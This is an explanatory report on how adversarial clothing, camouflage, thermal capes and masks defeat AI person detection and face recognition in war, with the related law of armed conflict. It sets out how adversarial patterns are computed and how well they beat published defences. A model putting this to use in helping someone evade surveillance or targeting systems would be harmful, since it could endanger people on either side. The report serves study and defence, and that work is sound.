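# Disguise, evasion and misidentification in AI target recognition under the laws of war

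## How machines recognise people as targets, and what the law asks before an attack

Target recognition is the use of software to find, classify or identify possible targets in sensor data, such as drone video, satellite images or a phone's location record. Armies use it because they collect far more of this data than their analysts could look through. People under observation change how they look or behave to make the software fail. Such evasion ranges from throwing a coat over a rifle to using an adversarial pattern, a printed design computed to make a particular kind of model give a wrong answer. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds both the side that uses the recognition system (the deployer) and the side that tries to make it fail (the evading party).

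Hiding from enemy sensors is an old practice. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study from the Asser Institute in The Hague, lists smokescreens against laser-guided munitions, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras and jamming against radar, and treats such countermeasures as generally lawful. Machine learning models make different kinds of mistakes from people. In Kwik's comparison, a human lookout may understandably mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, while a model may cope with the blizzard but make a serious error because of a bumper sticker.

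### Detecting, classifying, identifying

Software can do three different jobs with a picture of a person, and discussions of "AI targeting" often confuse them.

Detection means marking where in an image a person appears. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual output as a box and a class label, such as "person" or "truck", for each object. The box is given as the coordinates of one corner, a height and a width. Many models add a confidence score for the label and an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything. This output does not show who a person is or which side they are on.

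Classification puts a person in a category, such as soldier or civilian, or armed or unarmed. The software can only use what the sensor picks up, which in practice means clothing, carried objects, body size and movement. Identification attaches a name to the person. Face recognition does this by comparing a face with stored faces, and phone records can do it without a picture.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, illustrates all three with a fictional strike. A phone enters an area that an army is watching, and in the identification step, telecoms records link it to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A model then classifies him by rating, from 1 to 10, how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. It uses his contacts, posts and movements, with no camera image of a weapon or uniform, and he scores seven, which is the cut-off.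 Later a drone's software detects four people loading trucks and classes them as "military-aged males" from their size and gait, which cannot show whether Christo is one of the four or whether any of them is a soldier.

Even when face recognition identifies someone correctly, the army may be wrong about what that person does, because the software doesn't check why that person's name was put on the target list.

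### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Developers train a modern recognition system on pictures that people have labelled, rather than giving it a written description of a soldier. The model picks up whatever features go with each label. Good training data for military purposes is scarce. Kwik remarks that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are hard to find, unlike labelled pictures of dogs. Developers also sometimes hand the labelling to non-experts, and Kwik points out the problem with letting laypeople decide which person in a picture is a combatant. The finished model will tend to repeat their mistakes.

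Suppose a drone's camera films ten people on a road, four soldiers and six civilians. The model gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for "soldier". The soldiers score 0.95, 0.88, 0.71 and 0.46. The last soldier scores low because his rifle is under his coat. The civilians score 0.78, 0.52, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The highest-scoring civilian is a surveyor with a tripod over his shoulder. A score measures how closely a person resembles the soldiers in the training pictures, so 0.78 doesn't necessarily mean that 78 out of 100 people who look like the surveyor are soldiers.

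The system reports a soldier only when the score is above a threshold that a person has to choose. A false negative is a real target that the system misses, and a false positive is a person or object that it wrongly reports as a target.

| Threshold | Soldiers reported | Soldiers missed (false negatives) | Civilians reported as soldiers (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
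| 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold classifies everyone correctly, because the surveyor scores higher than two of the soldiers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the deployer needs a better model, a closer look, or information from another source.

If the soldier who scored 0.88 covers his rifle and helmet and his score falls to 0.45, a system with a threshold of 0.6 misses him. This adds a false negative but puts no civilian in danger. If the deployer then lowers the threshold to 0.4 to detect him again, the system reports both him and the civilian who scored 0.52. The false report of the civilian results from the deployer's response to the evasion, not from the evasion itself. Whether armies actually respond this way is an empirical question.

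The number of civilians present matters as much as the threshold. In a crowd of 1,000 people that includes ten soldiers, a system that correctly reports 90 percent of soldiers and wrongly reports 2 percent of civilians as soldiers will report nine soldiers and about 20 civilians, so fewer than a third of its reports will be correct. Over a trench where nearly everyone is a soldier, nearly all of the same system's reports will be correct. An error rate measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to how many reports will be wrong in another.

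### Who acts on the report

The consequences of a false positive depend on whether a person must approve the target before an attack. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes weapons that fire when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. A target profile is much the same as a target signature, the set of features that a system or its user treats as marking a target. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it, but a missile that only locks on to a target a person has already picked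 does not.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the difference as one of direct and indirect harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a human believes the output and acts on it. Human review is sometimes a solid safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, can turn the human into a passive approver. Airwars' fictional analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against Christo, skips part of it, and confirms the score.

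The same hardware can fall on either side of the line between the two, depending on a setting. The American Patriot missile system, Blanchard and Bruun's example, has a manual mode in which an operator decides whether to engage and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages by itself.

According to the ICRC, armies have so far typically used autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a human supervisor. If so, a person who tries to evade recognition today is more often trying to evade a decision-support system than a weapon that fires by itself. The ICRC also reports that armies are expanding the types of target and the situations in which they use these weapons.

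### Whom an army may attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 43 defines the armed forces as all the organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to a party to the conflict. Their members, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants, and the enemy may attack them whether or not they are fighting at that moment. Article 50 defines civilians as roughly everyone else, and requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

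Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone, including a combatant, who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly show an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Article 52 limits attacks on objects to military objectives, meaning objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage at the time.

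Two duties of the attacker apply throughout this report. Distinction (Article 48) requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The rule on precautions in attack (Article 57) requires them to verify a target, reduce harm to civilians, and stop an attack that proves unlawful. Both duties fall on people. In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

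Several important military powers never joined the treaty. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Distinction is also customary law, the body of rules that grows out of the general practice of states, and so it binds all states, according to a guide by Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a legal programme. The ICRC's casebook adds that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states, and it counts the fighters of armed groups among those a party may target. It is less settled how far the treaty's finer provisions, such as the one on doubt, bind states outside it.

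These categories depend on status and conduct, but a camera records appearance. "Military-aged male" is not a legal category. "Armed" is closer, but a civilian can carry a gun without taking part in a war. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft could look the same on video whatever his motive. He keeps his protection if he wants to sell the weapons, but if he means to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and the base's defenders may attack him while he does it.

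### What evasion does to a system

Evasion can make a recognition system miss a person, give a person a protected label, or detect a target where there is none. Engineers had classified attacks on detectors in a similar way before military lawyers took up the subject. Nguyen and colleagues list object vanishing, miscategorisation and object fabrication.

The evading party has to push a person's score below the threshold to hide that person from the detector. *TOG* (2020), a paper on attacks against real-time detectors, includes a photograph of someone riding a bicycle. After a computed change to the image, the detector found neither the rider nor the bicycle. That experiment altered the image file, which soldiers in a field cannot do to an enemy's drone. They would have to wear the pattern, which Nguyen and colleagues explain is harder because printers cannot reproduce every colour, and light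 and camera angle keep changing. Cruder methods can also work, since anything that breaks up the outline of a body can lower the score.

With a false label, the system still detects the person but assigns the wrong category. In another of the *TOG* attacks, the detector drew boxes around the rider and the bicycle but labelled both a bus, with at least 95 percent confidence. A high confidence threshold would therefore not filter out this error. In war, a false label is useful if it marks a person as legally protected. In a Lieber Institute post, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines soldiers whose specially made sunglasses make a tank's software class them as Red Cross staff. A soldier dressed as a farmer seeks similar protection through ordinary disguise. Both cases come close to perfidy, the crime of killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in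 a legal protection, whereas avoiding detection altogether looks more like camouflage.

A party can also try to make a system detect false targets. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that led Google's image classifier to label it a rifle, at around 90 percent certainty and from many angles. Kwik's post describes a fictional massacre based on this result, in which one side hands out such turtles at a market and the other side's automatic sentry guns shoot the people carrying them home. The turtle fooled an image classifier in a laboratory, which doesn't show that it would fool a weapon. The motive is plausible, though. As Kwik observes, a party under fire may want the enemy to waste ammunition and may not care whether it hits a tree or a bus. A party could also fabricate civilians. If a system holds fire when it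 detects too many civilians near a target, the evading party gains by making it report civilians who do not exist.

A disguise can affect face recognition in the same three ways. The system may find no match, match the wearer to a harmless person, or identify someone who has nothing to do with the war as a wanted man.

Vanishing and false labels make the deployer miss targets, and they endanger civilians mainly through the deployer's response, such as lowering a threshold or widening a signature. A false target endangers civilians immediately, because the system can report a civilian as a target without any such change, and an autonomous weapon would then fire on that person.

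## Clothing and camouflage that hide people from detectors

The simplest way to make a detector miss a person is to reduce what its sensor records. Foliage, fog and drab cloth lower the contrast between a body and its surroundings, for human viewers as much as for software. Thermal cameras make hiding harder because they form images from heat, and a warm body stands out against cold ground even in the dark.

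In Ukraine both armies now cover soldiers against the thermal cameras on drones, which the law of war permits. Cooperativa's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, describes Ukrainian volunteers who now concentrate on making capes that hold in most of the body's heat. Захарова's *В ВС РФ начали поставлять накидку, защищающую от тепловизоров* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, reports that a company in Voronezh has delivered more than 1,000 anti-thermal capes. That figure comes from the maker and indicates demand, not how well the capes work. ForUA's *Антитепловізійні плащі й тумани* carries a Ukrainian battalion commander's account of Russian infantry near Dobropillia, who move singly or in pairs under such cloaks and take advantage of the autumn fog. The commander says these groups move slowly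 and Ukrainian troops track and stop them, though a commander would be unlikely to say otherwise in public.

A cape of this kind weakens the thermal signal itself rather than exploiting a flaw in a model, so a pilot watching the thermal picture may miss the soldier too. Odd shapes and postures can hide a person from the software while leaving them in plain view of human observers.

The best-known example comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the sensor without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted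 for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

Scharre attributes the result to distributional shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data. This model's training data showed people walking and little else. The story describes one test of one early system, and Scharre heard it from a DARPA official. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a university magazine article, draws on the same book and gives the distance as 300 yards. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The more durable lesson is that opponents with a day to experiment will look for whatever the training data left out.

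### How a printed pattern lowers a score

An adversarial pattern can hide someone whom any human viewer would spot at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, trace the method for person detectors to a printable patch that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published in 2019. The designer places the pattern, in software, on the people in a large set of photographs and notes the highest "person" score among the detector's candidate boxes in each one. A computer then adjusts the pattern's colours step by step to bring that score down. If *p* is the pattern, *x* a photograph and *s*ᵢ the score of box *i*, the designer wants the *p* that minimises

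average over *x* of [ maxᵢ *s*ᵢ(*x*, *p*) ]

Designers try to lower the highest score because a single box above the threshold is enough for the system to report a person. The search for a pattern is efficient because a detector is a long chain of arithmetic, so anyone who has the model can calculate how each point of the pattern affects the score. Designers also vary the lighting, angle and size in software to prepare the pattern for real conditions.

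Some newer designs do more than lower the detector's confidence score. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also push the predicted boxes away from the body and disrupt the step in which a detector discards duplicate boxes. The attack was weaker when any one of these three aims was dropped.

The pattern need not resemble anything. People recognise a person by outline, posture and face, and treat the print on a shirt as decoration. A detector has no built-in rule for ignoring the print, and it does not learn to ignore these patterns in training, because the ordinary photographs it is trained on hardly ever include clothes designed to lower its score.

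Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, split images into layers, from fine detail to coarse, and compared computed patterns with 16 patches cut at random from ordinary photographs. The computed patterns had much stronger contrast in nearly every layer. They reason that a pattern on a small area of the body has to be strong to outweigh the normal features around it.

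That also suggests why covering the whole body works better than a patch on the chest. More printed area gives the designer more freedom and leaves less of the body for the pattern to outweigh. In a 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this by enlarging a patch used against a detector with a built-in defence. They measured average precision, a summary of detection accuracy in which 100 percent is perfect. At the usual patch size, the defended detector scored more than 53 percent and the undefended one 37 percent. Once the sides of the patch were one and a half times as long, the defence made no significant difference. Printed clothing can also stay in view when the wearer turns round and a chest patch would be hidden.

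### One outfit against nine defences

The same team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then printed a shirt and a pair of trousers to fool Faster R-CNN, a public detector trained on a public collection of everyday photographs. They also tested the detector with each of nine published defences in turn. Most of these either mask suspicious parts of the image before detection or limit abnormal values inside the model. Another, adversarial training, trains the detector on images altered to fool it.

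The team filmed two people, aged 22 and 28, turning in a circle in the clothes, and took frames from the video at even intervals. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no "person" box that scored above 0.5 and sufficiently overlapped the wearer. The attack success rate is the share of test images in which this happened.

| Defence added to the detector | Success of clothes computed against the undefended detector only | Success of clothes computed against three models together |
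|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| Masking of regions with unusually dense detail (IDBD) | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Trained defensive frame (UDF) | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Smoothing of sharp colour changes (LGS) | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Finding and repainting suspicious regions (Jedi) | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| Clipping of abnormal internal values in suspicious regions (APE) | 92.19% | 94.53% |
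| Second model that finds and removes patches (SAC) | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Second model that finds patches (NAPGuard) | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Clipping of internal values everywhere (FNC) | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The right-hand column shows the main result, which Zhang and colleagues give as 96.06 percent in their summary, and a success rate of at least 64.84 percent against every defence. The two models that search for patches had no effect, presumably because a whole outfit doesn't look like a patch.

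The middle column shows that clothes designed without regard to any defence beat the adversarially trained detector in only about one frame in 18. To beat it more often, the designers had to include it in their calculation, along with the undefended model and the one that clips internal values everywhere. The resulting outfit also beat the other seven defences, which were not part of the calculation. But all the defences protected the same basic detector, so the result doesn't show that the clothes would beat a detector of a different design.

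The percentages in the table are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. Each one is a whole number of 128ths, which suggests a test of about 128 frames, and those frames are far from independent because they show the same two people in the same clothes. The outfit worked less well against most defences when filmed from the side, where less of the printed cloth faces the camera. From the front, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of frames against every defence. Averaged over all angles, its success rate fell with distance against most defences but never dropped below 20 percent.

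### Computed camouflage

A garish shirt may hide its wearer from detection software but draw the attention of people nearby. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with a pattern that passes for ordinary camouflage. A computer selects and arranges small tiles in camouflage colours to cover the clothing. Some of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, a research institute of the Chinese armed forces.

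Most of their evaluation took place in simulation. They placed a 3D figure wearing the outfit in street scenes from a driving dataset, varied the weather and light, and kept 1,216 images for testing. The average attack success rate across a range of mainstream detectors was 86.2 percent. The 2019 patch had a success rate of 12.6 percent, but that figure comes from a single detector, YOLOv5, on which AdvTiles reached 97.5 percent.

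Random camouflage scored 12.8 percent on the same detector, so the 2019 patch did no better than a print not designed to fool it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 2019 design across the whole outfit, its success rate rose to 62.1 percent. Three other older designs, repeated the same way, reached 94.6 to 97.2 percent. Most of the gain over a single patch therefore seems to come from coverage. AdvTiles mainly adds a pattern that looks like something a soldier would wear.

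The computed pattern's success rate fell from 95.9 percent at 3 metres to 60.8 percent at 9 metres. Over the same range, the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8 to 32.2 percent, because the detector misses more people when they are further away, whatever they wear. The computed pattern's advantage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to about 29.

Wang and colleagues also made the clothes and filmed people wearing them, indoors and outdoors. From most angles around the wearer, the outfit hid the person in more than 90 percent of images, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This suggests that the pattern still works when printed on clothes and worn, but the main paper does not give the number of people who wore them.

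### Unknown models and moving people

An evading party will seldom have a copy of the enemy's detector, so it has to compute a pattern against another model and hope that it also works on the enemy's. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern computed against the detector YOLOv8 succeeded in 75.8 percent of simulated images on YOLOv5, 63.2 percent on the newer YOLO26 and 97.2 percent on FCOS, a detector from a different family. Yan and colleagues paired eight detectors with one another, and their patch lowered average precision to below 45 percent in every pairing, on a scale where the detector's own output without a patch counts as 100.

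Those tests were all digital. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed a real shirt, trousers and hat to evade YOLOv3 and filmed them in 200 clips. The clothes hid the wearer in 86.2 percent of frames on YOLOv3 and in 62.8 to 84.1 percent on four other detectors. Clothing designed without knowing the exact model may therefore be less effective, but it can still hide the wearer in most frames.

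The researchers' most useful result for anyone worried about drones is that the clothes hid the wearer for an entire clip in only 39.6 percent of clips. A camera records continuous video, and one bad frame may be enough to expose the wearer. The researchers also made clothes without the part of their method that computes the pattern over a whole walking sequence instead of single frames. Those clothes hid the wearer in 71.3 percent of frames, but for the whole clip in only 4.2 percent of clips.

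If a drone's camera takes 25 frames a second and the clothing fails to hide the wearer in 14 percent of them, spread evenly, the detector would mark the wearer three or four times a second. A system that alerts its operator to any single detection would find this person almost at once, while one that waits for several detections in a row might not. Studies that report only a percentage of frames therefore don't establish whether the clothing would hide someone from a particular system.

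### Other sensors

Computed patterns also work on thermal cameras, by rearranging the heat image instead of suppressing it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, put patches inside clothing that appear as dark squares on a thermal camera. Against the detector YOLOv9, the clothing succeeded in 80.11 percent of cases indoors and 76.85 percent outdoors. Randomly placed patches succeeded in 26.53 and 23.03 percent, so most of the effect came from the position of the squares rather than the loss of visible heat.

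Clothing can evade detectors even when they combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), volunteers in groups of two to four wore clothing designed to defeat both sensors at once. It evaded several such detectors in a test on 5,220 pairs of images taken from 116 videos. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes an outfit that the wearer can switch on. In the example shown, activation lowered the detection scores from 0.84 on the infrared detector and 0.85 on the visible one to below 0.4. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the wearer, but one with a threshold of 0.3 might not.

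Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, show how much the threshold can matter. They tested black-and-white printed clothing on an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each point rather than whole pictures. The table gives the share of short sequences in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Threshold | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
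|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold does not solve the deployer's problem. At 0.001, average precision indoors for this clothing was 0.0 percent. The detector reported somebody in every sequence, but correct boxes were either missing or lost among wrong ones. This is partly due to the detector's weak performance in general, since it reached only 9.1 and 15.1 percent at that setting with two sets of ordinary clothes. Still, the experiment produced the same trade-off as the earlier example of the surveyor with the tripod, because detecting the evader again meant accepting reports that were close to worthless.

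### The newest defences

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, from the same laboratory as the nine-defence test, describes a defence that exploits the strong contrast of adversarial patterns. The software splits each image into layers of detail, blurs every region where the contrast exceeds a cut-off, and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector. Blurring removes strong patterns, and a pattern faint enough to escape it should be too weak to fool the detector.

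Against simulated attackers who knew every detail of the defence, average precision across four kinds of patch and clothing was 68.69 percent, nearly 22 points higher than with the best earlier defence. With no attack, it was about 96 percent. The defence worked best against a simple patch (88.00 percent) and worst against clothing in low-contrast camouflage colours (54.64 percent). On a different detector, FCOS, average precision against camouflage clothing was only 31.77 percent. Without adversarial training, the blurring step gave almost no protection against this clothing (4.71 percent).

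The defence scored 100 percent on recorded videos of people in two older sets of adversarial clothing, but this is weak evidence for it. The patterns had been computed against a detector with no defence, and adversarial training alone already scored 99 and 100 percent on the same videos. The videos do show how quickly a pattern can go out of date once the deployer changes its model, and a deployer can send out new software much faster than an army can issue new uniforms. Chapple (2026), in *Zebra Trucks*, reports that AI experts similarly expect the striped paint on Russian military vehicles in Ukraine to work only for a short time.

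The defence increased the time needed to process an image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, a delay that would matter more on a small drone with a weaker chip. AdvTiles appeared four months later and uses the low-contrast colours that this defence handles worst, but the main results of Wang and colleagues include no defended detector.

### From the laboratory to a drone

Nearly all of these experiments used public detectors, whereas a military system may use an unpublished model trained on drone footage of soldiers in fields. Patterns that fool one public detector can also fool others, which is encouraging for the evading party. But public detectors often share training data and design ideas, so they probably resemble one another more than they resemble a secret military model. An army that captures an enemy drone with its software intact, however, could have much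 the same access to the drone's detector as the researchers had to theirs.

Distance is a bigger obstacle. Yan and colleagues tested their printed patch on people at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, within 30 degrees of face-on, and called 1.5 metres far range. Zhang and colleagues filmed mostly from a few metres away. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a person's shoulders cover about 200 pixels from 4 metres away but only about eight from 100 metres up, where most of the printed detail blurs into a plain colour. A zoom lens would partly make up for the distance. But small figures are harder to detect in any clothes, so distance can help the wearer even when it ruins the pattern.

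A drone also films from above, where it records mainly the head and shoulders. Zhou and colleagues came closest to this view, with simulated cameras looking down at 40 to 70 degrees, but from only 4 metres away. Their results suggest that headwear matters, because success with the real clothes fell from 86.2 to 61.7 percent of frames without the hat. For vehicles, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patches on and around cars, filmed from more realistic heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Those results may not apply to a walking soldier, who lacks the large, flat, rigid surface of a car roof.

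Results also vary widely between laboratories. An older camouflage-style design from 2023 had a success rate of 73.6 percent in the simulation by Wang and colleagues and about 41 percent in the one by Zhou and colleagues, who used a different detector and steeper camera angles. Both teams were promoting designs of their own. A success rate from one paper is therefore poor evidence of how well the same clothing would work in another setting, especially in a war.

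These tests measure only whether software detects the wearer. A computed pattern offers no more protection against a pilot watching the video than the cloth itself does, and a vivid one may make the wearer easier to see. Computed patterns help most where software searches far more footage than people can watch and nobody looks at an image until the system reports something. A soldier who expects both software and people to be watching needs clothing that works on both, which is why Wang and colleagues made theirs look like camouflage.

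## Disguised faces and the identification of individuals

A person who cannot avoid detection can still try to hide their identity. Face recognition depends on much finer detail than person detection, so a mask that has no effect on detection may make recognition much harder.

The software first finds the face and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a feature vector, an embedding or a template. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses 512 numbers for the face and one more for picture quality, or about two kilobytes per person. A list of 100,000 people would take up about 200 megabytes and fit on a phone.

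Developers train the network on many pictures of many people, until pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare a new face *a* with a stored face *b*, the software computes a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

If the score reaches the threshold, the software reports a match.

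The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms. In *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) illustrates the algorithms' progress with photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. Each developer uses its own scale, so one of the strong matches scored 0.41 while one of the failures scored 0.56. A threshold is therefore meaningless until someone has measured the errors it produces.

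A disguise works by changing the vector computed from the face. Grother distinguishes spoofing, in which someone tries to raise their score against another person's stored face, from evasion, in which they try to lower the score against their own. Evasion should usually be easier, because spoofing requires getting close to one particular vector of 512 numbers, while evasion only requires moving far enough away from one, in any direction.

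### Searching for people who may not be on the list

Face recognition software at a passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, while a search compares one face with everyone on a list. In a closed-set search, the person is certain to be on the list, so the software only has to rank the right entry at or near the top. Most people who pass an army's camera are not on its list, so the software also has to return no match for them. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes this open-set problem as having to "correctly identify or ignore" people in video.

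Open-set search is harder than closed-set search because it must reject people who are not on the list, which requires a score threshold. Some entry always ranks first, even for a stranger, and only its score can show that it is the wrong person. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish the match from a false one. A closed-set test counts those searches as successes, but they become false negatives when the threshold is high enough to keep strangers out.

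The length of the list matters too. If two strangers' faces wrongly match with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of matching someone on a list of *N* people is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is one in a million, this chance is about 0.1 percent for a list of 1,000 people, 1 percent for 10,000 and 9.5 percent for 100,000. These figures are only rough, because real comparisons are not independent and some algorithms adjust their scores for the length of the list. Still, an army that adds names to its list must accept more false positives or raise the threshold and miss more of the people it wants.

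Tests of open-set search report the share of people not on the list who trigger a match, which this section calls the false alarm rate, together with the share of people on the list whom the system misses. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, explain how NIST counts misses in video. In their example, the software loses track of a woman twice and so searches for her three times. Her score is below the threshold of 4.0 in two of the searches and 4.498 in the other, and NIST counts this as a success. A disguise therefore has to work for the whole clip, as adversarial clothing does.

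### What the best systems can do in 2026

Hom and colleagues also compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The table shows four of their six tests.

| Footage | People on the list | False positives at the threshold used | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
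| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Television and news footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The news footage remained the hardest because it often shows people from the side, and the stored pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. An army's footage and stored photographs may have the same problems.

The leading algorithms make few errors on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Klare's vendor talk, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), reports that accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by about a third. *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that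 in February 2026 software submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories. Weaker products are also good at one-to-one matching. According to Biometric Update, an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed about 1 percent of border photographs, with one false match per million comparisons.

By June 2026 Grother could say that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best and the database holds a photograph of the person that is not too old. The image must also be unmanipulated, with only limited problems of angle, light, blur and resolution. The exceptions he lists include deliberate attacks and occlusion, meaning anything that covers part of the face. An army searching for people who hide from it will run into those exceptions constantly.

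Outside these conditions, false matches can increase along with misses. Grother shows that pictures of two different people can get a high similarity score when one picture has only 32 by 24 pixels, and that turning the head away raises both kinds of error. A blurred face in a drone video may therefore cause the software to match a stranger to someone on the list or miss the right person.

False match rates also depend on the people being compared. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. Anyone who relies on an average error rate when deploying such a system could therefore get many times more false alerts in one country than in another.

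### Masks

The COVID-19 pandemic led NIST to run the largest public test of covered faces. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (July 2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, reported on 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. They used 6.2 million photographs of a million people and digitally added masks to the newer photograph in each pair. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3 percent of uncovered faces and about 5 percent of faces in the largest mask, which hid around 70 percent of the face. Some other algorithms that did well on uncovered faces failed to match between 20 and 50 percent of masked ones.

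For the median algorithm, a mask that left the nose uncovered multiplied misses by about 10, one in the usual position by 25, and one that reached nearly to the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many misses as rounder ones, and most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, for reasons that Ngan and colleagues could not explain. Masks mostly reduced false matches, in which a stranger matches somebody's stored photograph, though usually by less than half.

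Developers adapted quickly. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported that by November 2020, 65 newer algorithms had a median miss rate about 25 percent lower than that of the older ones. The best missed between 2.4 and 5 percent of masked faces, which made them about as accurate as the best algorithms had been on uncovered faces in mid-2017.

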